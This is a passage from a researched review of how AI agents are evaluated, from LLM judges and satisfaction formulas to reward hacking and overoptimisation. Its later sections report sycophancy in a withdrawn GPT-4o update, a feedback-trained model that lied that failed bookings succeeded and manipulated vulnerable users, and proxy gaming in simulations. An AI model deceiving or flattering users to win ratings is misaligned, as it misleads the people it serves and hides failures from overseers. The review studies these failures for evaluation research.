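Maintainers judge a finished change, but the developer who asked for it also experiences the session that produced it. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) score whole sessions. They gave agents 16 programming tasks, based partly on interviews with programmers about their recent work. A language model played the user twice for each task, once neutrally and once rudely, so each agent went through 32 sessions.

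An LLM judge, GPT-5.4, scored each session on the final result, compliance with instructions, avoidable mistakes, pleasantness and the use of tools. Formal checks, such as unit tests, gave a separate pass or fail. Across 15 systems, the average scores had these correlations:

| Aspect | With the formal checks | With the other four aspects, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Final result | 0.65 | 0.83 |
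| Compliance with instructions | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Avoidable mistakes | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Pleasantness | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Use of tools | 0.40 | 0.81 |

The five aspects are closely correlated. Pleasantness and the avoidance of mistakes correlate at 0.96, which makes them almost the same measurement. Good agents may be good at all five, or the judge may show a halo effect, since the same model scored every aspect from the same record. Campbell and Fiske's method would require a second kind of judge to distinguish these explanations.

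The correlation of 0.66 between formal checks and pleasantness is higher than most correlations between scores and ratings in games or customer service. However, it is calculated from averages for whole systems, which range from very good to poor. Among the 11 systems on the leaderboard that passed at least 75% of the formal checks, the correlation falls to about 0.33. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash both passed exactly 75% of the checks, but their pleasantness scores were 80 and 39.

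Podivilov and colleagues also divide each score by the system's overall quality index, the average of all six scores, to see whether the aspects differ once general quality is removed. Formal checks and pleasantness then correlate at −0.74, and the researchers conclude that some systems earn more of their total from formal checks and others from pleasantness. The correlation doesn't mean that pleasant agents fail more checks, and the division itself could produce much of it. Pass rates differ less between systems than pleasantness does, so dividing by overall quality gives weak systems a high relative pass rate and low relative pleasantness.

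The pleasantness scores also depend on which model does the judging. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same pairs of sessions, one from each model, they disagreed about the winner in 23% of 157 comparisons. On pleasantness, both judges preferred their own family's agent in 11 comparisons and the other family's agent in none. Podivilov and colleagues report that in small internal trials their judge agreed with human raters at least as well as the raters agreed with each other, but they have not yet published a study of this agreement. They work for Explyt, which makes one of the agents they tested.

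### Instructions and human preference

Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make a direct comparison with people's preferences in *SWE-IF*, first titled *Vibe Checker*. They suspected that programmers choose code partly by whether it follows instructions unrelated to its output. For example, a user may ask for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers with a loop. A function that calls itself instead gives the right numbers and passes the tests, but it isn't what the user asked for.

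Zhong and colleagues wrote 30 such instructions, about things like line length, documentation and error handling, each with a program that checks compliance. They added these instructions to two existing sets of tasks, one of practical programming and one of contest problems, and tested 31 language models. With five instructions per task, even the best models followed all five in fewer than half of the practical tasks. The extra instructions also made most models' code fail more tests, although none of them changed what the code was supposed to do.

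They then combined two scores for each model:

combined score = *α* × instruction following + (1 − *α*) × tests passed

*α* is a weight between 0 and 1. They compared the result with ratings based on more than 800,000 votes on coding questions from LMArena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. On the practical tasks, the ordinary correlation peaked at *α* = 0.4 and the rank correlation at *α* = 0.7. Instruction following alone had a rank correlation with the votes more than 0.1 higher than passing tests alone. On the contest problems, passing tests was the better single predictor.

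The best mixture could not have done worse than either score alone, because *α* can be 0 or 1, so only the size of the improvement matters. Zhong and colleagues describe it as a clear margin. They chose *α* on the same 31 models that they used to measure the correlation, so the margin would probably be smaller on new models. The weight also depends on how widely each score varies, so a weight of 0.4 does not mean that instructions make up 40% of what voters care about.

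The voters had not given these 30 instructions, and they judged chat answers rather than an agent's changes to a project. Models that follow formatting rules may also explain their code better, and voters may have been responding to that. In *AgentLens*, rankings on IFBench, a general test of instruction following, had a correlation of −0.41 with the overall quality index across 11 models. With so few models, the true value could be well above zero. Still, the contrast is a reason to check which instructions a test uses before treating its score as a sign of what programmers like.

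## Predicting human judgement from measurable behaviour

Zhong and colleagues predicted programmers' votes better by combining two automatic scores than by using either alone. In the 1990s, researchers tried a similar idea on telephone services that looked up train times. They recorded what happened in each call, asked callers how satisfied they were, and fitted a formula to predict satisfaction from the recorded behaviour. With an accurate formula, an airline could estimate how passengers would rate an agent without asking all of them.

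### Task success minus costs

Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), proposed this formula:

performance = *α* × N(*κ*) − *w*₁ × N(*c*₁) − *w*₂ × N(*c*₂) − …

Here *κ* (kappa) measures task success, each *c* is a cost such as the length of the call, and *α* and each *w* are weights. N puts the measures on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation (the typical distance from the average).

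Kappa compares the details that the caller and the system exchanged, such as cities and departure times, with an answer key:

*κ* = (*P*(A) − *P*(E)) ÷ (1 − *P*(E))

*P*(A) is the share of details that match the key, and *P*(E) is the share that would match by chance. If 79.5% match and 7.9% would match by chance, kappa is (0.795 − 0.079) ÷ (1 − 0.079), or 0.78. Unlike a pass/fail score, kappa gives partial credit, but it gives a slow train and an express the same score.

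The weights come from linear regression, which finds the values that bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to callers' ratings. Walker and colleagues illustrate this with 16 invented calls, eight to each of two systems. The checking system confirms each detail before moving on, while the quick system moves on and relies on the caller to correct it. These are their averages:

| | Checking system | Quick system |
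|---|---|---|
| Task success (kappa) | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances per call | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Utterances spent on repairing misunderstandings | 27 | 10.1 |
| Satisfaction | 2 | 3.5 |

The regression gives

performance = 0.40 × N(*κ*) − 0.78 × N(repairs)

The total number of utterances drops out because it rises and falls with the number of repairs.

One of the invented callers gets the right train after ten repair utterances. Across all 16 calls, kappa averages 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.35, and repairs average 18.5 with a standard deviation of 12.3. Her call therefore has an N(*κ*) of (1 − 0.75) ÷ 0.35, or 0.71, and an N(repairs) of (10 − 18.5) ÷ 12.3, or −0.69. Its performance is 0.40 × 0.71 + 0.78 × 0.69, or 0.82. Another caller gets the right train after 30 repairs, and the performance of his call is −0.44. Both calls would get a pass/fail score of 1, but she rated the system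 4 and he rated it 1.

The quick system averages 0.44 and the checking system −0.44, even though the checking system completes its task more reliably. The formula accounts for 92% of the variation in satisfaction, but the data are invented, so this figure doesn't show how well the method works on real callers.

### Weights from real callers

Litman and Pan, in *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* (1999), fitted the formula to TOOT, a telephone service for train timetables. Twenty people who had never used a spoken dialogue system made four calls each. After every call they answered eight questions, and the sum of their answers, from 8 to 40, was their satisfaction. Of the many measures that Litman and Pan recorded, three remained in the formula:

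satisfaction = 0.45 × N(speech recognition) + 0.33 × N(task success) − 0.14 × N(elapsed time)

The formula accounted for 55% of the variation in satisfaction, so its predictions correlated with the ratings at about 0.74. That is higher than most of the correlations in games or customer service, but it probably overstates how well the formula predicts satisfaction. Litman and Pan chose the measures and fitted the weights on the same 80 calls they used to calculate the 55%. Satisfaction also overlapped with the measures meant to predict it, because two of the eight questions were whether the system had understood the caller and whether the schedule had been easy to find.

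Call length had the smallest weight, although many researchers at the time assumed that efficiency was central to performance. This result gives little support for judging an airline's agents mainly by how quickly they finish.

The weights may not suit other people or systems. TOOT's callers were all novices, and someone who calls every morning may care more about speed than a first-time caller does. In Hanabi, experienced players rated one agent much lower than novices did. The largest weight in TOOT's formula is for speech recognition, which has no role in a typed conversation. Walker and colleagues advise caution about applying a fitted formula to another agent or task before researchers have tested it on many agents and tasks.

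### What the formula should predict

TOOT also shows why the choice of rating matters. It had a guided style, which asked specific questions and confirmed every answer, and a free style, which let callers say what they liked and confirmed nothing. Ten of the 20 callers could change the style during a call, five starting with each. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave these average answers:

| Starting style | Speech understood correctly | "Did you know what you could say?" | Would use it regularly |
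|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | 83% | 4.45 | 3.60 |
| Free | 76% | 3.85 | 3.80 |

A developer would start with the guided style to help callers know what to say, but might start with the free style to get them to come back. Five callers per style are too few to show that the difference of 0.2 is real. But a formula fitted to the sum of all eight answers would hide such a conflict between two answers, because both count towards the same total.

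Being able to change the style seems to have mattered in itself. Among callers who started with the free style, willingness to use TOOT regularly averaged 1.70 without that option and 3.80 with it. Among those who started with the guided style, it rose only from 3.50 to 3.60, while speech recognition got slightly worse. Litman and Pan suspect that callers accept small losses in performance in return for a sense of control.

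### Correcting predictions with ratings

Walker and colleagues point out that once the weights are known, researchers no longer need to collect ratings. But without new ratings, nobody would notice if the predictions became less accurate as the callers or the system changed. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a safer method, which uses a small set of human ratings to measure and correct the errors in a much larger set of predictions.

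*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of this method, called PULSE, to OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Each time the agent stopped working, its user could rate it from one to five stars. The study covered more than 36,000 sessions with about 15,000 people, but users rated only 1,747 sessions, or about 5%.

Chen and colleagues then trained several models to predict the rating from 15 features of a session. The features included the tone and number of the user's messages, the type of task, signs that the agent had ignored an instruction or skipped tests, and whether anyone had uploaded the code to the project's shared copy. They preferred a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

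For each version of the agent, they estimated average satisfaction as

estimate = average rating + *λ* × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

where *λ* (lambda) determines how much the predictions count.

Suppose 100 airline passengers rate their conversations, and their average rating is 4.1. A model predicts an average of 3.9 for those 100 conversations and 3.7 for another 2,000 that nobody rated. With *λ* = 1, the estimate is 4.1 + (3.7 − 3.9), or 3.9. The rated conversations seem to have gone slightly better than usual, so the formula lowers the average. With *λ* = 0.5 the estimate is 4.0, and with *λ* = 0 it is the average rating, 4.1.

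If the model's predictions were all half a point lower, they would be 3.4 and 3.2 instead of 3.9 and 3.7. The difference would still be −0.2, so the estimate would not change. If the rated conversations are a random sample, the model's average prediction should differ between rated and unrated conversations only by chance. The correction therefore averages out to zero over many samples, however biased the model is. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, prove that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed *λ*.

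The proof does not cover cases where users decide for themselves whether to leave a rating. In the OpenHands data, users sent more messages in rated sessions than in unrated ones, but the other features differed little. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that users who left no rating had similar problems. But two sessions can be similar in all 15 features even if one user was content and the other annoyed. If annoyed users tend to leave without rating, the estimate will be too high.

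### The gain in precision

Gao and colleagues show that when unrated items far outnumber rated ones, the share of human ratings that predictions can replace is about the square of the correlation between predictions and ratings. They compare two systems on the same inputs, so the correlation is between differences in score. With a correlation of 0.5, a developer could get the same precision from 75 ratings as from 100 without predictions. The sign of the correlation doesn't matter, so even a metric that usually scores the worse answer higher can reduce the number of ratings needed.

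By this rule, PULSE should have gained very little. On sessions held out from training, the forest's predictions correlated with users' ratings at 0.29. The square of that is 0.08, which should narrow the confidence intervals by about 4%. Chen and colleagues report that the intervals narrowed by 39.5% on average, which would normally require a correlation of about 0.8. With logistic regression, a simpler model whose correlation was 0.24, they narrowed by only 4%.

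One possible explanation is that the forest was predicting ratings it was trained on. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) requires the predictor to be trained independently of the rated data. A forest can nearly reproduce the ratings it was trained on, so it would seem far more accurate on those sessions than on new ones, and the intervals would be too narrow. Chen and colleagues held sessions back when they measured the forest's accuracy, but do not say whether they did so when they calculated the intervals.

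The answer affects some of their conclusions. From ratings alone, the difference in satisfaction between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an interval from −4.0% to 11.8%, which includes zero. Adding the forest's predictions narrowed this to between 2.0% and 8.1% in favour of the newer model. An interval only 4% narrower than the original would still have included zero. The finding that users were more satisfied when they could see the agent's plan also became significant only with the predictions. The preference for Claude Sonnet 4 over GPT-5 is more secure because it was significant from the ratings alone, with an interval from 1.3% to 13.6%.

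### Users' ratings and benchmark results

GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks for coding agents. However, Chen and colleagues matched each benchmark with the most similar user sessions and found that users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven types of task. The gap was largest for writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 led by 19 percentage points on the benchmark but users rated it 17.9% lower.

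Chen and colleagues also report a negative correlation between the two sets of differences, given as −0.18 in a table and −0.11 in the text. But the seven pairs of differences they publish have a correlation of about 0.30, which becomes −0.35 if one type of task, the repair of failed automatic checks, is left out. Seven points are too few to establish a correlation in either direction, especially when some of the human averages may rest on as few as 35 ratings. The better evidence of a conflict is that users were less satisfied with the model that did best on most of the benchmarks.

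### LLM judges

A model like PULSE's needs hundreds of ratings before it can predict anything, but an LLM judge can start with none because a developer only has to describe what to look for. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) explains that LLM judges are appealing because people can judge meaning but are slow and expensive, while older automatic metrics are fast but miss much of the meaning. An LLM judge can recognise that two differently worded apologies are equally good, which a program that compares words with a reference answer cannot do.

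*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes two common ways to use a judge. The judge can compare two answers or grade one at a time. The number of possible comparisons grows quickly with the number of agents, and 100 agents make 4,950 pairs. Grading needs only one judgement per answer, but it may miss subtle differences, and the grades can shift when the developer replaces the judging model.

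Judges also make systematic errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, a preference for answers in a particular position, and biases in what the model knows, besides the approval of bad work and the rejection of good work. If a developer knows how often a judge makes the last two errors, she can correct its overall pass rate:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*)

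Here *t* is the share of good conversations that the judge approves, and *f* is the share of bad ones. If a judge approves 90% of good conversations, 30% of bad ones and 72% overall, the true pass rate is (0.72 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), or 70%. The correction is wrong if the judge is less accurate on some kinds of conversation, such as refusals, and one agent has more of these than another. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* therefore allows for different error rates in different groups.

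Grading more items with an automatic metric doesn't remove the metric's systematic error. Gao and colleagues used an LLM-based metric to compare machine-translation systems and calculated 95% confidence intervals from its scores alone. The large number of scores made the intervals very narrow, but they contained the true difference in human ratings only about 30% of the time. When they used the same metric to supplement a small set of human ratings, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from the human ratings alone.

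Language models used as judges mainly erred by rating users' satisfaction with coding agents too low. Chen and colleagues gave three language models the full record of each session and asked how satisfied the user was. Their ratings were off by 1.7 to 2.1 stars on average, compared with about one star for the trained models. OpenAI's o3 rarely gave five stars, although users' ratings averaged 4.07. The trained models had an advantage because they had learned from real ratings how generous users are. The two groups were much closer in how well their ratings correlated with users' ratings, at 0.14 to 0.23 for the judges and 0.24 to 0.29 for the trained models. A developer could correct much of the judges' bias by comparing their ratings with a few from users, but the correlations would remain weak.

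*TOM-SWE* (2025) reports a much more favourable result. GPT-5 played users with written profiles and scored coding agents on their behalf. In a check of 30 scores, the correlation with human evaluation was 0.86, and the true figure is probably above 0.7 even allowing for the small sample. But the reviewers were assessing simulated users with written preferences, such as a dislike of long series of questions. A judge has to guess real users' preferences, because the record of a session doesn't include them.

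### Evaluators built from a few ratings

A judge's instructions may also leave out what people care about. Ryan and colleagues designed AutoMetrics to discover the criteria from a small set of ratings, which can be as simple as thumbs up or down. The program works in several steps:

1. A language model proposes criteria for the task, and the program turns them into 17 LLM judges. Most grade a single criterion, and others follow a detailed rubric or learn from rated examples.
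2. The program adds metrics from a library of 48 that earlier researchers designed, then selects the 30 that seem most relevant.
3. It runs these 30 on the rated examples and uses a form of regression suited to overlapping measures to find the weights that best predict the ratings.
4. It keeps the five metrics with the largest weights and fits the formula again, then removes any new judge whose score falls as people's ratings rise.

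The result resembles the formula for TOOT, except that a language model proposes most of the measures. Developers can read the criteria and their weights, which makes a poor criterion easier to notice. In three data sets large enough to test, accuracy stopped improving after about 80 ratings.

Ryan and colleagues compared AutoMetrics with an LLM judge that received the same instructions as the human raters. Using the open model Qwen3-32B for both, they found these values of Kendall's tau with human judgements:

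| Task | Plain LLM judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Helpfulness of a chatbot | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Product descriptions | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Code completion | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Travel plans | 0.28 | 0.37 |

AutoMetrics did better on all five tasks, but the difference was small on the first two. Even its highest value, 0.38, means that it would order only about 69% of pairs as people did, if there were no ties. Code completion was difficult for both methods, perhaps because the human signal was whether a programmer accepted a suggestion, which can depend on what she intended to write next.

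The travel plans show that a formula fitted to a few ratings can be unreliable. When GPT-4o-mini replaced Qwen, tau for AutoMetrics fell to −0.03, while the plain judge reached 0.20. AutoMetrics had only 37 rated plans to learn from. Among 20 metrics unrelated to people's ratings, one would be expected to pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, and a regression on few examples can give such a metric a large weight. In a separate test on the travel plans, AutoMetrics did better with only its newly written judges than when it also used the library. Ryan and colleagues therefore leave the library out when a developer has fewer than 80 ratings, and they recommend that an expert check the chosen metrics.

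They also found that metrics built with one language model work less well when another model runs them. A company that upgrades its judge would need to repeat the fitting, so it should keep its ratings.

### One index or separate figures

All these methods produce a single number, which lets a developer rank any set of agents. *AgentPulse* (2026) ranks 50 agents by an index that combines four factors, including benchmark results and what people write about each agent. To check that the index reflects more than its own inputs, the paper compared only the benchmark and sentiment parts with outside signs of adoption for 35 of the agents, and found a rank correlation of 0.52. This suggests that the index is related to popularity, but popularity also depends on price and marketing, so it is weak evidence about ease of use.

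Any such ranking depends on the weights. In the invented train example, the quick system ranks higher because repairs count about twice as much as task success. The checking system would rank higher if task success counted about 2.8 times as much as repairs. A railway might well choose those weights if a wrong answer would strand its passengers.

Fitting the weights to satisfaction shows how strongly each measure predicts callers' ratings, which may differ from how much it matters to them or to the railway. A caller who unknowingly writes down the wrong departure time may give a high rating. If many callers do this, the regression will give task success a low weight, even though the mistake makes them miss their trains.

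Standardising the measures can also make the ranking of two agents depend on which others are in the comparison, which fixed scales would prevent. Suppose an airline gives equal weight to success and ease of use. The reliable agent succeeds 10 percentage points more often than the easy one, but its ease rating is half a point lower. If the standard deviations across all agents are 10 points for success and 0.4 for ease, the reliable agent leads by 1 standard deviation on success but trails by 1.25 (0.5 ÷ 0.4) on ease, so the easy agent ranks higher. Then the airline adds another agent that passengers rate as very hard to use, which doubles the standard deviation for ease to 0.8. If the spread of success rates stays the same, the reliable agent now trails by only 0.63 on ease and ranks higher than the easy one, although neither agent has changed.

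Reporting success, cost and satisfaction separately avoids the hidden weights of a combined index. If one agent is better on all three, no weights are needed to choose it, and otherwise the people choosing can see what they would give up. Chen and colleagues tested a version of OpenHands that condensed its session record sooner, which they estimated would save half a cent per step. They found no significant change in satisfaction. Someone who sees both results can decide whether the saving justifies the remaining risk that users are slightly less happy, whereas the weights in an index would already have fixed that trade-off.

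Separate figures often don't settle which agent ranks higher, and a company still has to release one version. It can set minimum levels for success and satisfaction and choose the cheapest agent that meets them, or it can publish an index together with its parts and weights. Either way, the satisfaction figure should come from people's ratings, with predictions only as a supplement. An LLM judge can rank very different agents well and still misjudge close ones, as the policy judge in *GAUGE* did. In Hanabi, even the best behavioural measure left most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained.

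## What happens when agents are trained on scores or on ratings

An airline with a metric that predicts passengers' ratings could use it to select the highest-scoring of many versions of an agent, or to train an agent to score higher. Both uses favour behaviour that was rare when researchers validated the metric, so a metric can pass a validation study and still be a poor target for selection or training.

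### Selecting on a weak score

Suppose score and quality both follow normal distributions and have a correlation of 0.2, about the same as Siu and colleagues found between a Hanabi team's score and people's ratings once they left out the random agent. A developer keeps the top 1% of candidates by score. Their average score, in standard deviations above the mean, is

height of the bell curve at the cut-off ÷ share kept = 0.0267 ÷ 0.01 = 2.67

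Their average quality is 0.53, which is the correlation (0.2) times this figure (2.67). That is better than about 70% of all candidates, but roughly three in ten of the selected ones are worse than the average candidate. Keeping only the top 0.01% would raise the average score to 3.96 and the average quality to 0.79. The developer would have to produce 100 times as many candidates to gain this extra quarter of a standard deviation in quality.

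Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe the simplest cause, a score that equals quality plus unrelated noise. The expected gain in quality is then

gain in score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

With a correlation of 0.2, quality accounts for 4% of the score's variance. If one standard deviation of quality adds one point to the score, the top 1% score 13.3 points above average, but 0.53 of those points come from quality and the rest from luck.

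This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The score rises much more than quality does, but higher scores still mean higher quality on average.

### When training breaks the correlation

Training can do more damage than selection because it can produce behaviour that nobody has seen before. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and uses average speed as a proxy. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But self-driving cars trained to raise the average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

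An airline could make the same mistake with call length. Short calls may get high ratings because they are the ones that went smoothly, but an agent trained to keep calls short could end them early.

Laidlaw and colleagues define *reward hacking* by comparison with a base policy, which is the behaviour the designer had in mind when choosing the proxy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that behaviour. Reward hacking occurs if an agent optimised for the proxy then earns less true reward than the base policy did. They found this in all four of their realistic settings (higher figures are better):

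| Setting | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Insulin control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

The last column shows their remedy, a penalty for departing from the base policy. The best form of the penalty depended on the setting. Developers of chatbots usually penalize changes in the agent's actions, but small changes can add up. In the insulin simulator, an agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step acted much like the base policy, yet its patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore prefer to penalize changes in the situations the agent reaches.

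They also prove a minimum for the gain in true reward, with gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy:

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × *χ*²)) ÷ *r*

*r* is the correlation under the base policy, and *χ*² (chi-squared) measures how far the trained agent's mix of situations and actions has moved from the base policy's. The gain in the proxy cannot exceed √*χ*². With a correlation of 0.2, the formula guarantees an improvement only if the agent's proxy gain is more than 98% of that maximum. With a correlation of 0.9, 44% is enough. The theorem therefore guarantees very little for proxies as weak as most of those in games and customer service.

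The penalties did better in the experiments than the theorem guarantees, but the table shows each one at the strength that scored best on the true reward. An airline would need some human ratings to find that strength. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that enough training could exploit even the large model that supplied the chatbot's "true" reward.

### How quality rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so their standard of quality was a large reward model, a language model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised answers for a small model's score and scored those answers with the large one.

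They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured how far the answers had moved from the starting model by the distance *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the average logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become, and for best-of-*n* it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*. These curves fitted the results:

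- best-of-*n*: true reward = *d* × (*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: true reward = *d* × (*α* − *β* ln *d*)

The constant *α* describes the early gain and *β* the later loss. Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25. Choosing the best of 148 answers gives a distance of 2 and a true reward of 1, the highest possible. Choosing the best of 22,000 gives a distance of 3 and a true reward of 0.75. At a distance of 4, which takes about 24 million answers, the true reward is back to 0, although the small model's score has kept rising.

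Noise alone can't produce this fall, because under the simple noise model, quality rises whenever the score does. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the small model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the small model may give high scores to answers that are far too long. Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, and training on more comparisons also helped.

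The researchers chose the best-of-*n* curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. But a reward model stood in for people throughout, so the experiment leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they want.

Later work found similar declines with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) examined training on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the rubric score and a separate reference score first rose together. The reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%.

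A decline can also start almost immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward rose in training while its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only four of its earlier mistakes. Its answers became longer, with more citations and more legal jargon. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward stayed near 0 during training.

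But an imperfect proxy does not have to lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who describe other patterns under different conditions, including steady improvement and a decline followed by a recovery. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation can reach.

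### How much optimisation the ratings can support

Gao, Schulman and Hilton could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the average gain over the starting model is at most

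*σ* × √(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(1 + 2*pM*))

Here *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of possible answers relevant to a given request. Suppose *p* is 0.001 and *σ* is 1. With 300,000 comparisons, the gain cannot exceed 3.58, however large *K* is. Doubling the comparisons raises this limit only to 3.77. An airline with few ratings should therefore stop optimising early, and collecting somewhat more ratings would not let it go much further.

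Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, choosing among up to 8,192 answers to each request. With their smallest reward model, the square root of log *M* accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, while *M* accounted for 57.1%. But log *M* without the square root did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when they added noise to the comparisons. The evidence is therefore much stronger for diminishing returns than for the exact formula. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied the preferences, and the experiments selected or reweighted existing answers without training a new model. The rule still needs to be tested with people and with trained agents.

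### An update that users liked

Training on people's ratings removes the reward model's errors, but the raters' own errors remain. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

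The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It said user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update was not a controlled experiment, so it doesn't show how much of the shift came from the ratings.

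In OpenAI's usual checks, the model did well on most offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' unease.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records only whether someone liked an answer when they read it, so it can't show whether the advice turned out well.

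OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user tests look good, which gives holistic review a role that ratings cannot fill. But vague unease from a few experts will sometimes be a false alarm, and always acting on it would hold back some good updates.

### Agents that learned to deceive users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) isolated the effect of user feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

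In one set of tasks, a user asked the agent to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error. The user could not see the tool and tended to give a thumbs-down when the agent admitted the failure. The agent learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Customer satisfaction can be a poor measure of whether an agent succeeded, and in these tasks, training on it rewarded the agent for lying.

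In simulated therapy conversations, the model also learned to encourage harmful behaviour among users who would reward it for doing so, while behaving appropriately with the others. This happened even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. An average rating, or a review of a few hundred random conversations, could easily miss the problem.

As remedies, Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples to the training data and using LLM judges to filter out bad conversations. Both helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation. The model often did no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

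The experiment shows what training on such feedback can do, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real users. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and the descriptions of the vulnerable users hinted at gullibility or dependence, which made those users easier to recognise. The booking result depends on fewer assumptions, because any passenger who can't see the database might thank an agent for a false confirmation.

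Learning a reward model from preferences can introduce further errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A service agent trained on this model could learn to apologise instead of solving the problem.

### Rewarding success and collaboration

Some researchers have tried to avoid these failures by rewarding task success and ease of use together. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with this reward for a whole conversation:

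reward = task success − length penalty + interactivity

The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. An LLM judge grades interactivity from 0 to 1. To calculate the reward for a single message, the program simulates several possible continuations, with a language model playing the user, and averages their rewards. A clarifying question can then earn credit for the better answer it leads to, whereas rewarding only the immediate reply would favour a confident guess.

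Task success rose on all three of their tests with simulated users. These are the results for the version trained with a method called online DPO, compared with the original model and with the same model when a prompt told it to ask questions:

| Measure | Original | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the intended document | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
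| Correct maths answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The absolute gains are modest. Of 200 maths problems, the trained model solved about eight more than the prompted one. Interactivity rose much more, from 46 to 92 out of 100 on the document task, but an LLM judge had also rewarded interactivity during training.

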